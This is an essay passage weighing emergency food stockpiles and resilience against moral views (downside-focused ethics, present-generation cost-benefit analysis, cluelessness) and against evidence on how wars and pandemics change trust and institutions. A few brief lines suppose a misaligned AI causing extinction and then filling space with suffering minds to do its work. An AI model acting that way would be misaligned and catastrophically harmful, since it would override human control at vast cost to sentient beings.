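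People can get a negative K from their forecasts or from their values. Suppose that 99 per cent of future people will have wonderful lives, each worth 1, and 1 per cent will live in constant misery. If a miserable life counts as heavily as a wonderful one, the average is 0.98. If it counts 100 times as heavily, the average is −0.01. Two people who weigh misery in these different ways would disagree about whether this future should happen, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

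### Views that focus on preventing the worst

Moral views are "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, they mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. People may hold such a view because they give suffering much more weight than happiness, see little value in creating additional happy people, give strong priority to whoever is worst off, or care most about preventing violations of rights. Giving suffering only slightly more weight than happiness would not usually be enough. People with downside-focused views can still disagree sharply. Someone who cares only about suffering would see nothing lost in an empty universe, while someone who gives extreme suffering 1,000 times the weight of great happiness would still regret losing a future almost free of suffering.

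People with downside-focused views worry most about suffering on an astronomical scale, which could happen if a cruel or indifferent civilisation spread to other star systems. Suppose continuing as we are on Earth involves one unit of suffering, and a badly run settlement of space involves a million. If each has a 10 per cent chance, turning every Earthbound future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation. Cutting the chance of the terrible settlement from 10 to 9 per cent would prevent about 10,000. People with these views therefore put little effort into creating utopias.

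Downside-focused views also give little reason to prioritise preventing extinction, because an extinct humanity can't spread suffering through space. Survivors might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, but as far as anyone can tell there is none to relieve. The main exception is extinction caused by a misaligned AI, which might then settle space itself and create vast numbers of suffering minds to do its work. Even here, downside-focused views favour some kinds of safety research over others, since an AI that almost shares human values could lead to worse outcomes than one that ignores them.

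The verdict is less clear for nuclear wars and pandemics, because most such catastrophes would probably delay the settlement of space rather than prevent it. If civilisation had a 90 per cent chance of recovering, averting the catastrophe would reduce expected suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation were at least 11 per cent more likely than ours to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. With an 80 per cent chance of recovery, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The rebuilt civilisation might well be worse, with harsher values and more hostile states. But the memory of collapse could make people more careful, and slower growth without easy fossil fuels could spread power more evenly.

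A food plan raises the same problem. Suppose it increases the chance of recovery after a nuclear war from 90 to 92 per cent, and a rebuilt civilisation would have a 10 per cent chance of causing astronomical suffering. To avoid increasing the overall risk of such suffering, the plan has to lower that 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent. It might do so by preventing wars over food and preserving decent institutions. But a quick recovery leaves less time for the brutality of a collapse to fade before people build AI that could lock in their values.

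People with downside-focused views can support other kinds of preparedness more confidently. International cooperation, better government decision-making, more time before irreversible choices about AI, and AI systems that people can still correct after deployment would all make events less likely to get out of control. These measures also appeal to people who hope for a very good future, provided the measures prevent suffering without also preventing the happy lives that would exist alongside it.

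Seed stores and bunkers are harder to justify on these views. But hardly any moral view favours extinction, and many people care intensely about preventing it. Defenders of downside-focused ethics have therefore argued for accepting work to prevent extinction as part of a fair bargain in which some effort also goes towards preventing the worst futures. They also warn against trying to make extinction more likely, since cooperating with other people offers much better ways to reduce suffering. The bargain gives them a reason to tolerate a seed store out of respect for other people's values, even if it doesn't serve their own.

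### Counting only people alive today

For someone who counts only the present generation, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a forum summary of work by Alexandrie and Eden, repeats the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent catastrophe would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill 80 million more. On this view, nearly all the reason to prepare comes from catastrophes short of extinction.

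That reason alone may justify a lot of spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war) to get at least a 17 per cent chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a disaster over the next decade is around 1 per cent, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

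In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of programmes that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. If these programmes cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is still more than the programmes would cost.

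The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number in this calculation, as it rests on judgement. On the same conservative assumptions, the programmes would fail the test if they cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people now alive count. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but that would mean removing more than a quarter of all the risk they count. Their case on pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes would cost. Such pandemics have come about once a century, so a 0.2-point cut would remove about a fifth of the risk.

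Most of these programmes aim to prevent or contain a catastrophe, but the same calculation applies to resilience. Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war per century is equivalent to about 0.5 per cent per decade. Suppose a food plan would lower each American's chance of dying after such a war by one percentage point. Over a decade, it would save about 17,000 lives in expectation, worth some $60 billion after discounting. A plan that costs less than this is justified without appealing to future generations, even if nobody knows how it affects P or K.

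Discounting nearly eliminates trajectory impact from this kind of analysis. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit worth $1 trillion in 500 years is worth about $380,000 today, and at 7 per cent it is worth less than a cent. A measure that preserves democracy through a famine would still be valued for democracy's benefits to people now alive, but a reform whose benefits begin in 2200 would be given almost no value.

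Shulman and Thornley allow one way around this, which is to count what living people would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. Their main example is refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly any of the people alive today, but if Americans were willing to contribute $5 each per year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The same reasoning would apply if people were willing to pay for better institutions in the distant future, though refuges mainly serve survival.

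A survey they cite suggests how much this willingness could vary. When Schubert and colleagues asked people whether extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, 23 per cent agreed. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the question drew attention to long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when it asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These are opinions about how bad extinction would be, not amounts people would pay to prevent it, but they shift as the formula would predict, since survival matters more to people who expect a better future.

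Governments that followed this approach would leave some long-term work undone. Shulman and Thornley think the loss would be small, because the best ways to reduce existential risk also save enough present lives to pass the test, and further measures add less. In their example, either safer research or pathogen monitoring alone would halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens, but adding the second would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. They also argue that voters would reject a government that raised taxes and cut medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk. They want people who care about the distant future to respect this limit in politics while trying to persuade others to share their concern. Their argument covers only existential risk. Someone who cares most about trajectory could lose far more, because constitutional reforms may do little for present citizens.

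Work on survival has a wider base of support because people share an interest in staying alive. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a commenter argued that more people will join efforts to prevent extinction than efforts to change civilisation's trajectory, which makes survival easier to work on but leaves trajectory more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing and pointed to how much the United States alone would be willing to pay to avoid extinction. Another commenter, replying to *Against Maxipok*, similarly argued that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around because it seems to require fewer shared commitments. That is true among people who value survival, but someone with a downside-focused view would consider it a substantial commitment.

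### When nobody can foresee the effects

Some people accept that the distant future matters but doubt that anyone can improve it on purpose. Greaves's *Cluelessness* begins with a person who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's journeys home, then which children some of them conceive, and then everything those children and their descendants do. These effects don't fade over time or reliably cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be around 100 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the value of the help.

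Greaves doesn't think this should trouble the helper. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. She calls such cases simple. In a complex case, there are reasons to think one option's distant effects will tend to be better, different reasons to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bednets save children from malaria but also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so treating them as equally strong would be arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

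By her definition, the political effects of a food reserve look complex. By preventing hunger, the reserve might save either a democracy or an autocracy that would otherwise have fallen. Historians could offer evidence about each possibility, but there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose that the stockpile raises K by 0.002 on one estimate and lowers it by 0.002 on another, equally reasonable estimate. If K starts at 0.10, the stockpile is worth 0.00262 on the first estimate and −0.00062 on the second. One rule permits any option unless an alternative is better on every estimate, so people may either build the stockpile or not. A stricter rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so neither choice is permissible.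 Greaves allows that a sceptic may be right to reject this approach and tell people to settle on a single best guess.

A reliable gain in survival can sometimes be enough for people with different values and forecasts to back the same measure. If no reasonable estimate put the fall in K above 0.001, the stockpile's existential impact of 0.001 would outweigh the damage on every estimate, and everyone who wanted humanity to survive could support it. But this holds only if K is also positive on every estimate. Someone whose estimates of K range from −0.10 to 0.10 can't tell whether a gain in survival is good.

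Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reports that political and economic experts often forecast badly, in some settings little better than chance, and that accuracy falls as the period lengthens. He knows of no body of forecasts that looks more than a century ahead, so there is no direct evidence of how well people predict over thousands of years. Tarsney uses precise probabilities and refers readers to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen for a version of the challenge with imprecise ones, like the sets that Greaves describes.

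According to Tarsney, a lasting improvement requires a new state that is better than the alternative, that people can bring about, and that will last. The alternative would also have had to last. Preventing extinction clearly meets this final condition, because humanity would otherwise stay extinct. Reforms often don't meet it. If a country would have adopted a better constitution 50 years later anyway, adopting it now gains only 50 years. In Tarsney's models, the far future still matters most to people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions that result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits.

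Unpredictability alone doesn't remove all of a reform's expected value. Tarsney imagines that a society's moral values drift at random, as likely to improve as to get worse in each period. A reform that improves those values by one step still leaves them one step better on average, at every later date, than they would otherwise have been, though nobody could ever identify the effect. The expected benefit would fade only if something pulled values back towards where they would have gone without the reform.

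### The case against trying to improve futures

People can't push the future in a better direction without knowing which direction is better. The forum post *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (Davidmanheim, 2025) argues that most attempts to improve the long-run future would probably help in many plausible futures and do harm in many others, and that we don't know how likely each of these futures is. Avoiding extinction is the exception, because its likely causes are well known and people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers. By contrast, no single factor controls "future value".

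If a reform has a 55 per cent chance of doing some amount of good and a 45 per cent chance of doing the same amount of harm, its expected value is only a tenth of what it would be if the good were certain. The same reduction would cut the stockpile's trajectory impact from 0.00162 to 0.00016 and raise existential impact to about 86 per cent of the total. Even a measure that advocates of Flourishing supported could then get most of its value from survival.

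A commenter replied with a list of people who had changed the future for the better, including those who abolished slavery, won votes for women, banned poison gas and secured free HIV treatment. Most did so by fighting for concrete changes in their own time. Davidmanheim mostly agreed, but thought the commenter overstated the role of protest. The list is evidence against the claim that nobody can improve society deliberately. But the commenter picked only successes, and none of these reforms is old enough to show what happens over a thousand years. The list supports preparedness measures that improve institutions now more than it supports designs for a distant future.

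Two other commenters expected technology to make the future easier to influence. One thought people would get better at designing self-perpetuating institutions. The other argued that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals could determine what happens for as long as civilisation lasts. Davidmanheim replied that giving AI such goals is the problem of AI alignment, which most people would class as work on existential risk. Davidmanheim added that without much more progress, such agents would almost certainly bring disaster. Another commenter said that alignment also improves long-run futures, so nobody can call one aim tractable and the other hopeless when the same work serves both.

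The exception for extinction also rests on a prediction. One person replied that anyone who values survival for its long-run effects must have some model of what the survivors will do. If people can influence whether humanity survives, they may be able to influence some other part of that model. Davidmanheim rightly objected that people can want to prevent extinction without being utilitarians or caring about the very long run. People who count only the present generation are an example. But someone who defends survival by its effects over millions of years must believe that K is positive, which people with downside-focused views dispute.

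### Whether general measures escape the problem

Generality helps when people don't know which catastrophe will come. A food plan that works after a war, an eruption or an asteroid strike is useful whichever happens. In each case its immediate effect is that more people eat, which is enough reason for someone who cares only about people alive today to support it.

Covering many disasters helps much less with long-run effects. An investor who buys many shares can expect some losses and gains to offset each other, but a society will probably use its food plan once, if at all, so the plan's effects in different disasters won't average out. The same doubt can apply to every disaster the plan covers. If a quick recovery is dangerous because harsh values would still be widespread, it is dangerous after an eruption as well as after a war. The doubt is greater still for broad measures such as building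 trust in government, whose effects are harder to trace.

Option-preserving policies avoid some of these predictions, but they still require predicting that later people will choose better and that waiting won't do lasting damage. Steering requires the most foresight because it pushes the future towards outcomes people favour today, for example by spreading particular values before a lock-in.

| View | Resilience | Option-preserving policy | Steering |
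|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a good future | Yes, for survival and perhaps for trajectory | Yes, unless delay adds too much risk | Yes, if the effects last |
| Expects a bad future, or is downside-focused | Only if it improves the surviving society enough | Yes, where it prevents the worst lock-ins | Yes, away from the worst futures |
| Counts only people alive today | Yes, if it saves enough lives for its cost | Only where living people benefit | Rarely |
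| Doubts that anyone can predict distant effects | Yes, for lives saved soon; for long-run survival only if the future is probably good | Weakly, since delay has unpredictable effects too | No |

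## What past catastrophes did to values and institutions

David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, thinks that resilience helps the long-term future mainly by improving Flourishing and only secondarily by preventing extinction. He argues that people who can still eat, trade and cooperate after a disaster will keep better values than people who have to fight over what is left. If he is right, a plan for feeding people during a nuclear winter could greatly improve civilization's long-term trajectory, even if the winter would not have killed everyone.

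When Denkenberger put this view to MacAskill, MacAskill agreed about preventing catastrophes but wasn't yet persuaded about resilience, and wanted Denkenberger to spell out that argument. He said a nuclear war would do great long-term harm without causing extinction, because it would do most damage to North America and Europe, where many of the leading democracies are, and leave the world less democratic. He also thinks the present world is unusually democratic compared with the average outcome if history were rerun many times.

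An argument for preventing a war doesn't automatically support preparing to survive one. Suppose democracies hold half of the world's power, and a war destroys 60 per cent of their power and 20 per cent of everyone else's. Democracies then hold a third of what remains, even though nobody has changed their mind about how to govern. If a food plan saves people in democracies and autocracies at the same rate, that share stays at a third. It would rise only if democracies such as New Zealand and Argentina prepared better than other countries, or if hunger changed how people wanted to be governed.

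Denkenberger's reasoning is that hunger and scarcity change how people behave. If a nuclear war wrecked industry without blocking sunlight, people could recover faster by running vehicles and generators on wood gas, a fuel made by heating wood. He expects that fewer people would then kill each other over scarce goods, that values would be better as a result, and that global totalitarianism and AI systems with bad values would both be less likely. In a nuclear winter, he expects countries to ban trade and fight over food unless they realise they could feed everyone by cooperating. In a pandemic, cleaner indoor air and temporary housing for workers could limit the damage, and backup supplies of heat, food and water would help if the electricity failed anyway. He adds that resilience makes a complete collapse less likely.

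Denkenberger calls global totalitarianism an existential catastrophe, so some of this may count as Surviving rather than Flourishing. Either way, his argument depends on a society's preparations affecting what it becomes after a disaster.

The nuclear winter example also depends on what countries expect of each other. Suppose a country that keeps exporting food scores 10 if its trading partners do the same and 0 if they don't. If it closes its ports, it scores 6 either way. A country will then keep exporting only if it thinks its partners are more than 60 per cent likely to do so. A food plan that reduced the harm of exporting while others hoarded, raising the 0 to 4, would lower this threshold to 33 per cent. A plan that only made isolation more comfortable, raising the 6 to 8, would increase it to 80 per cent. A national plan that assumes all trade has stopped could therefore make a trade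 ban more likely, unless the government plans to share the surplus.

Denkenberger is right only if catastrophes make values or institutions worse, preparation prevents some of that harm, and the difference lasts. Researchers have studied the harm in some detail and know a little about how long it lasts, but they have hardly any direct evidence on whether preparation reduces it.

### Cooperation and hostility after war

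The best-known evidence seems to contradict the first step of Denkenberger's argument. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 16 studies of people who had lived through wars, in countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Georgia and Nepal. People who had experienced violence, or whose families had, were more cooperative than people who had not. The difference was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

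Three teams studied Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians. In a survey of over 10,000 households three to five years after the war, 44 per cent of respondents said someone in their household had died in it. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. They also joined more groups and did more work on local roads.

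This cooperation was mostly limited to people's own groups. Eight years after the war, another team asked people in Sierra Leone to divide rewards between themselves and a stranger. Victims of violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people when the stranger came from their own village, but not when the stranger came from a distant one. Young street footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards. Across all the studies with suitable data, violence increased generosity and fairness towards people's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The increase towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance, though only four estimates dealt with outsiders.

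Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, repeated the earlier analysis with the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries and found less encouraging results. The table's figures from the earlier analysis allow for effects that differ between wars, and only the figure for experimental games is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Change across 16 studies, in standard deviations (2016) | Result across 172 studies (2025) |
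|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups | +0.12 | Increase, perhaps overstated |
| Leading or helping to run the community | +0.17 | No consistent effect |
| Generosity and fairness in games | +0.18 | No consistent effect on altruism or fairness |
| Trust in other people | −0.04 | No consistent effect |
| Voting | −0.01 | No consistent effect |
| Hostility towards wartime enemies | Not covered | Increase |
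| Attachment to one's own side | Not covered | Increase |
| Authoritarian attitudes | Not covered | No consistent effect |

The increases in hostility and group loyalty largely held up when Barceló looked only at studies where exposure to violence was close to random. They also held up in tests for selective publication, but the increase in group membership shrank. People can join more groups while trusting fewer people. In Kosovo, violence reduced trust but increased political participation, according to research cited in FREE Policy Briefs (2025). In Tajikistan, where the civil war had set neighbours against each other, victims trusted people from their own village less, especially where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet they took part in more local associations, where people can choose whom they meet.

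This evidence is mixed for Denkenberger's argument. Violence doesn't seem to make people more authoritarian in general, which makes one possible route from a nuclear war to global totalitarianism less likely. But it does make them more hostile to the other side, and countries that hate each other are less likely to share food. A food plan couldn't prevent much of this hostility, because the bombs would cause it before anyone went hungry. After an eruption, there would be no enemy at first. Hostility would come later if countries fought over supplies, and a food plan could help prevent those fights. So a plan may do more for survivors' values after an eruption than after a war, even if it feeds the same number of people.

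Violence sometimes has good effects too. Barceló cites studies in which victims became more willing to support refugees, and others in which the descendants of displaced people in Greece and the United States were more open to them. A war can also increase political trust among people who fear it but aren't caught up in it. *Conflict Abroad and Political Trust at Home* (2025) used a large survey that was under way in eleven European countries when Russia invaded Ukraine, and found that the invasion raised people's trust in their own politicians, parties and parliaments. But these countries still had working parliaments and full shops, so the result is a poor guide to how people would feel about a government that couldn't feed them.

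### What these comparisons leave out

Nearly all the war studies compare people who suffered more violence with people in the same country who suffered less. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot show what a war did to the society as a whole. Suppose a war lowered cooperation by 0.50 standard deviations among people it barely affected and by 0.42 among its victims. Both groups would be less cooperative than before, but a comparison of the two would suggest that violence had increased cooperation by 0.08. The results on authoritarian attitudes have the same problem. If a war increased support for strongman rule across the whole population, victims and non-victims might still hold similar views.

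These studies also measure what individuals think and do, whereas MacAskill's worry concerns how countries are governed. After its war, Sierra Leone had more than a decade of peace and several rounds of elections, and national power passed between its main parties. Other countries have gone from one civil war to the next. Historians and anthropologists have argued that war helped turn chiefdoms into states and strengthened existing ones. But a strong state can be a tyranny, and the case for trajectory impact requires better institutions, not just stronger ones.

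Catastrophes have also helped to break up bad institutions. Many historians think the Black Death of the 14th century weakened serfdom in western Europe, because workers became scarce and could demand better terms. In much of eastern Europe, however, landowners later imposed harsher serfdom. Where a disaster would weaken a bad institution, resilience can help to preserve it, just as it can protect good ones. If fewer serfs had died in western Europe, the survivors would have had less bargaining power, though this is no reason to let people die.

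### The 1918 influenza

Pandemics, unlike wars, involve no human enemy, and the evidence on how they affect trust is quite different. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed between 50 and 100 million people, many of them young adults. *Epidemics and trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, 2021) examines whether it made the survivors less trusting. Because nobody was running surveys on trust at the time, the study uses Americans whose families had come from 18 other countries as a substitute.

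Aassve and colleagues assume that people inherit some of their trust or distrust of others from their parents and grandparents. They used a regular American survey that, between 1978 and 2018, asked people whether most others can be trusted and where their ancestors came from. They divided the respondents by whether their ancestors had probably emigrated before or after 1918, then checked whether the gap in trust between the two groups was larger for families from countries where influenza had killed more people.

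For each additional death per thousand inhabitants in the home country, the descendants of people who emigrated after the 1918 influenza pandemic were 1.4 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted. This estimate adjusts for differences in income, schooling, political institutions and migration, and for whether the country was neutral in the First World War. Trust had not been diverging in this way among families who emigrated between 1891 and 1910, which makes it less likely that trust was already following a different trend in the countries with high mortality.

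The result comes from a small number of countries and depends on several guesses. The survey did not record when families arrived, so the researchers inferred it from birth dates, assuming 25 years between generations. Emigrants may also differ from the people who stayed behind. If trusting people were more likely to die of influenza because they kept meeting others, fewer of them would have emigrated afterwards, and trust would appear to fall even if nobody had become less trusting. The researchers could not test this, but they cite other research suggesting that trusting people follow health advice more closely and are less likely to catch a disease. In that case, the true effect would be larger than their estimate.

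The researchers think the loss of trust came less from the disease itself than from watching institutions fail. Hospitals were short of staff, no treatment worked, and the Red Cross in rural Kentucky reported that people were starving because healthy neighbours were too frightened to go near them. Trust in medicine also fell among the descendants, though trust in the federal government did not. In neutral countries, where newspapers could report freely on the pandemic, trust fell further, by 2.2 points for each death per thousand people. The researchers infer that people lost trust when they could see how bad things were. But they also suggest that wartime censorship increased suspicion by causing mistakes in communication. Censorship may have both protected trust by hiding the severity of the pandemic and damaged it by increasing suspicion, but the paper does not separate the two effects.

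### Whether preparation reduces the harm

If trust falls because institutions fail, preparation could protect it by helping institutions succeed. Denkenberger's argument depends on this step more than any other, but there is little evidence about it. Aassve and colleagues mention a 2019 study of Ebola by Flückiger, Ludwig and Önder, which found that effective public action against outbreaks may have increased trust in government. The study found no strong effect on people's trust in each other.

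Ebola reduced trust in Liberia's institutions. *The impact of the Ebola virus disease (EVD) epidemic on agricultural production* describes a survey of 622 people in Liberia, in which those who reported cases in or near their community trusted the country's institutions less than those who did not. Almost 45 per cent of respondents said their trust in the government had declined during the epidemic, and almost 42 per cent said the same of their village chief. These findings are consistent with the idea that a good response protects trust and a poor one damages it, but also with the simpler explanation that people near an outbreak are more frightened and angrier, however good the response.

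COVID-19 seems to have changed trust very little, at least at first. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* compared people's trust in others during the pandemic with the level researchers would have expected beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference was −0.04 after adjustments to make the sample more representative, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.13. A large immediate fall is therefore unlikely in that population. This could mean that modern health services limited the harm, or just that COVID-19 was less deadly than the 1918 influenza. A survey taken during a pandemic also can't measure its effects on the trust of later generations.

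Alfani, who worked on the influenza study, suggests in Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu* that a strong government response to a pandemic could bring greater unity and solidarity, though he calls this scenario highly hypothetical.

A direct test would compare places that suffered equally severe disasters after different amounts of preparation. This is hard because governments don't hand out food reserves at random. Places where people trust each other are probably better at preparing, so they would come out of a disaster with more trust even if the preparations did nothing to protect it. Researchers would need a case where chance gave one district a full granary and left a similar district without one.

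Until someone finds such a case, the argument depends on the likely mechanism. Aassve and colleagues describe two opposing effects in their review of earlier work on natural disasters. Rebuilding together can make people trust each other more, while poverty can force them to fend for themselves. Food, fuel and shelter mainly reduce the poverty, so this account favours Denkenberger. Knowing about a plan could also help, if people panic less when they expect to eat. But if the plan failed, a government that had promised to feed everyone could lose more trust than one that had promised nothing.

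Preparation can also soften a crisis without improving what follows. *What comes after the polycrisis?* (Assadourian, 2025) sorts measures by whether they help during a "polycrisis" (a set of environmental, political and economic crises that make each other worse), afterwards, both or neither. Seawalls might protect a city for a few decades at great cost and then become useless. Preserving knowledge of midwifery, water purification and simple medicine might do little to soften the crisis but help the people who come after it a lot. These are Assadourian's judgements, and he doesn't measure the effects. He cites a study of Japan's 2011 tsunami in which community centres and similar places were more strongly linked to good recovery than seawalls were. Better recovery isn't the same as better values, but the finding suggests that a preparedness programme could gain more from strengthening communities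 than from building higher seawalls.

### From local disasters to a global one

The influenza estimate shows how badly these results can fail when extended to larger disasters. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of a population would mean 100 deaths per thousand. If trust fell by 1.4 percentage points for each death per thousand, it would fall by 140 points, but it cannot fall by more than 100. The effect must level off somewhere, but no country in the data lost enough people to show where. It might also change direction if very severe losses drove survivors to depend on each other.

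Societies that recovered from past disasters usually had help from places that were still intact. Sierra Leone's peace agreement followed a large deployment of British and United Nations troops. West Germany and Japan became democracies after the Second World War under occupation by countries whose institutions had survived. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody able to help. Local recoveries, even if they all went well, are therefore weak evidence that the world would recover well from a global collapse.

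This gives Denkenberger a stronger argument than the one he made to MacAskill. If recovery depends on outside help, a few countries that survive largely intact could affect institutions far beyond their borders. New Zealand's food plan would then do more for Flourishing than one would expect from a country of five million, provided it could still reach other countries. A sceptic could object that intact countries may also conquer their neighbours, and that an autocracy with large food stores would be well placed to do so.

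Local studies may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because victims of a civil war live near their attackers and may see them every day, whereas most survivors of a nuclear war would never meet anyone from the other side. Bauer and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an attack from outside can unite a nation, while a civil war between ethnic groups makes it harder to build one. A united nation might protect its own democracy well but still refuse to sell food to the country that bombed it.

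### How long the harm lasts

The harm in these studies does not fade quickly. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that the effects of war on cooperation declined over the first 12 years, and Barceló found that the time since a conflict made little difference to people's hostility. The influenza study found lower trust in people born decades after the pandemic. VoxEU's *Pandemics and social capital*, a column about the influenza research, mentions a growing literature arguing that the Black Death shaped behaviour well into the 20th century.

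Even 600 years is a tiny part of a future that might last a million years. Researchers who look for traces of the Black Death are also more likely to publish when they find some, so the known cases probably overstate how long the effects of disasters usually last. For a loss of trust to affect the whole future, something has to make its consequences permanent before trust recovers, and Denkenberger's example is AI. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects leaders to depend on AI advice while AI is advancing very fast. He hopes for AI systems with enough moral character to push back when a leader's aims are selfish or narrow, but a generation hardened by war might prefer systems that told it how to win.

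How much this adds to K depends on four numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe severe enough to open the stockpile, and that the stockpile would then prevent a quarter of the harm to values and institutions. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that something makes the remaining harm permanent, and that the full harm, if permanent, would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives a rise in K of 0.025 per cent, from 0.10 to 0.100025. The stockpile example assumed a rise of 2 per cent, 80 times as much. With the smaller figure, trajectory impact is about a fiftieth of existential impact, so almost all of the stockpile's impact comes from making survival more likely.

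Higher figures reverse this result. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, the stockpile prevents half of the harm, the chance of permanence is 50 per cent and the full harm would reduce the future's value by 30 per cent, then K rises by 2.25 per cent. Denkenberger's view is therefore possible, but it requires high figures at every step. The historical evidence gives some support to the idea that catastrophes do harm, but very little to any particular figure for how much of that harm a stockpile would prevent.

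If harm to values fades over time, a measure that reduces the initial harm can still leave people with worse values when they build advanced AI, because it may also bring AI sooner. Suppose the harm halves every 25 years, and a nuclear war delays advanced AI by 75 years. An eighth of the initial harm, or 12.5 per cent, remains when AI arrives. Now suppose a food plan prevents a quarter of the initial harm but also speeds up recovery, so that AI arrives after 50 years. A quarter of the reduced harm then remains, which is about 19 per cent of the initial harm without the plan.

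If the harm never faded, the plan would help, leaving 75 per cent of the harm instead of all of it. If the harm took about 60 years to halve, the plan would neither help nor hurt. At that rate, only 13 per cent of the harm would disappear in 12 years, too little for the war studies to detect. So evidence that effects persist for a decade or so can't show whether a faster recovery would improve or worsen the values people bring to an irreversible decision. The influenza's long-lasting effect is better evidence that the plan would help, if one trusts the method.

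### Whether a rebuilt civilisation would be worse

Denkenberger's last point was that resilience makes a collapse less likely. He is very uncertain whether people who rebuilt after a collapse would have better values. But he thinks present values are fairly good compared with those we could have had, so he considers preserving this civilisation a net benefit. MacAskill's belief that the world is unusually democratic supports the same conclusion, because if we have been lucky, a rebuilt civilisation would probably be closer to the average.

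We have only one history, so we can't observe how civilisations turn out on average. For most of recorded history, most people lived under rulers they could not vote out, which is some evidence that democracy is a lucky exception. It may instead be what tends to happen once societies become rich and educated, in which case a rebuilt civilisation would probably become democratic again when it became rich. People are also poor judges of their own values, so someone raised in a civilisation that admired conquest might look back on its history and feel just as fortunate as we do.

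Assadourian thinks present civilisation is badly mistaken to treat the Earth as an endless supply of resources and a place to dump waste. He hopes survivors will build something different, but fears they won't. He recalls Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks preserve scientific texts for six centuries after a nuclear war. Civilisation returns, scientists rediscover nuclear weapons, and this time nobody survives. The monks did everything a preparedness planner could ask, but whether their work was good for the world depended on what later people wanted to do with it.

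Denkenberger and Assadourian could therefore agree about what would happen after a collapse and still disagree about whether it would be an improvement. Denkenberger thinks a rebuilt civilisation with less industry and slower growth would probably be worse off. Assadourian thinks its people may have learned from the collapse, though he also wants to avoid the suffering a collapse would cause and supports many measures to soften it.

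Even someone confident that a second civilisation would be worse should not expect this to add much to a stockpile's trajectory impact. Suppose futures without a collapse are worth 0.02 more, on average, than futures in which people have to rebuild. To raise K by 0.002 in this way alone, the stockpile would have to prevent a collapse in a tenth of the futures in which humanity survives. If the difference were 0.05, it would have to prevent one in 4 per cent of them. Few people think that a collapse followed by recovery is that likely, or that a stockpile could prevent it that reliably.

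## What preparing itself does to power and risk

An emergency food plan starts to change a country long before anyone needs the food. Officials gain food stores to guard and emergency powers, and leaders may become less afraid of the disaster. These effects occur even if the disaster never comes, so they could matter more than what the plan does in a famine.

### Resilience of what, to what, for whom

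The ecologist C. S. Holling introduced resilience as a technical term in 1973. Building on his work, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, define resilience as the size of the disturbance a system can take before it shifts into a different state, controlled by different processes. They ask "resilience of what to what?" because nobody can measure resilience without first specifying the state and the disturbance.

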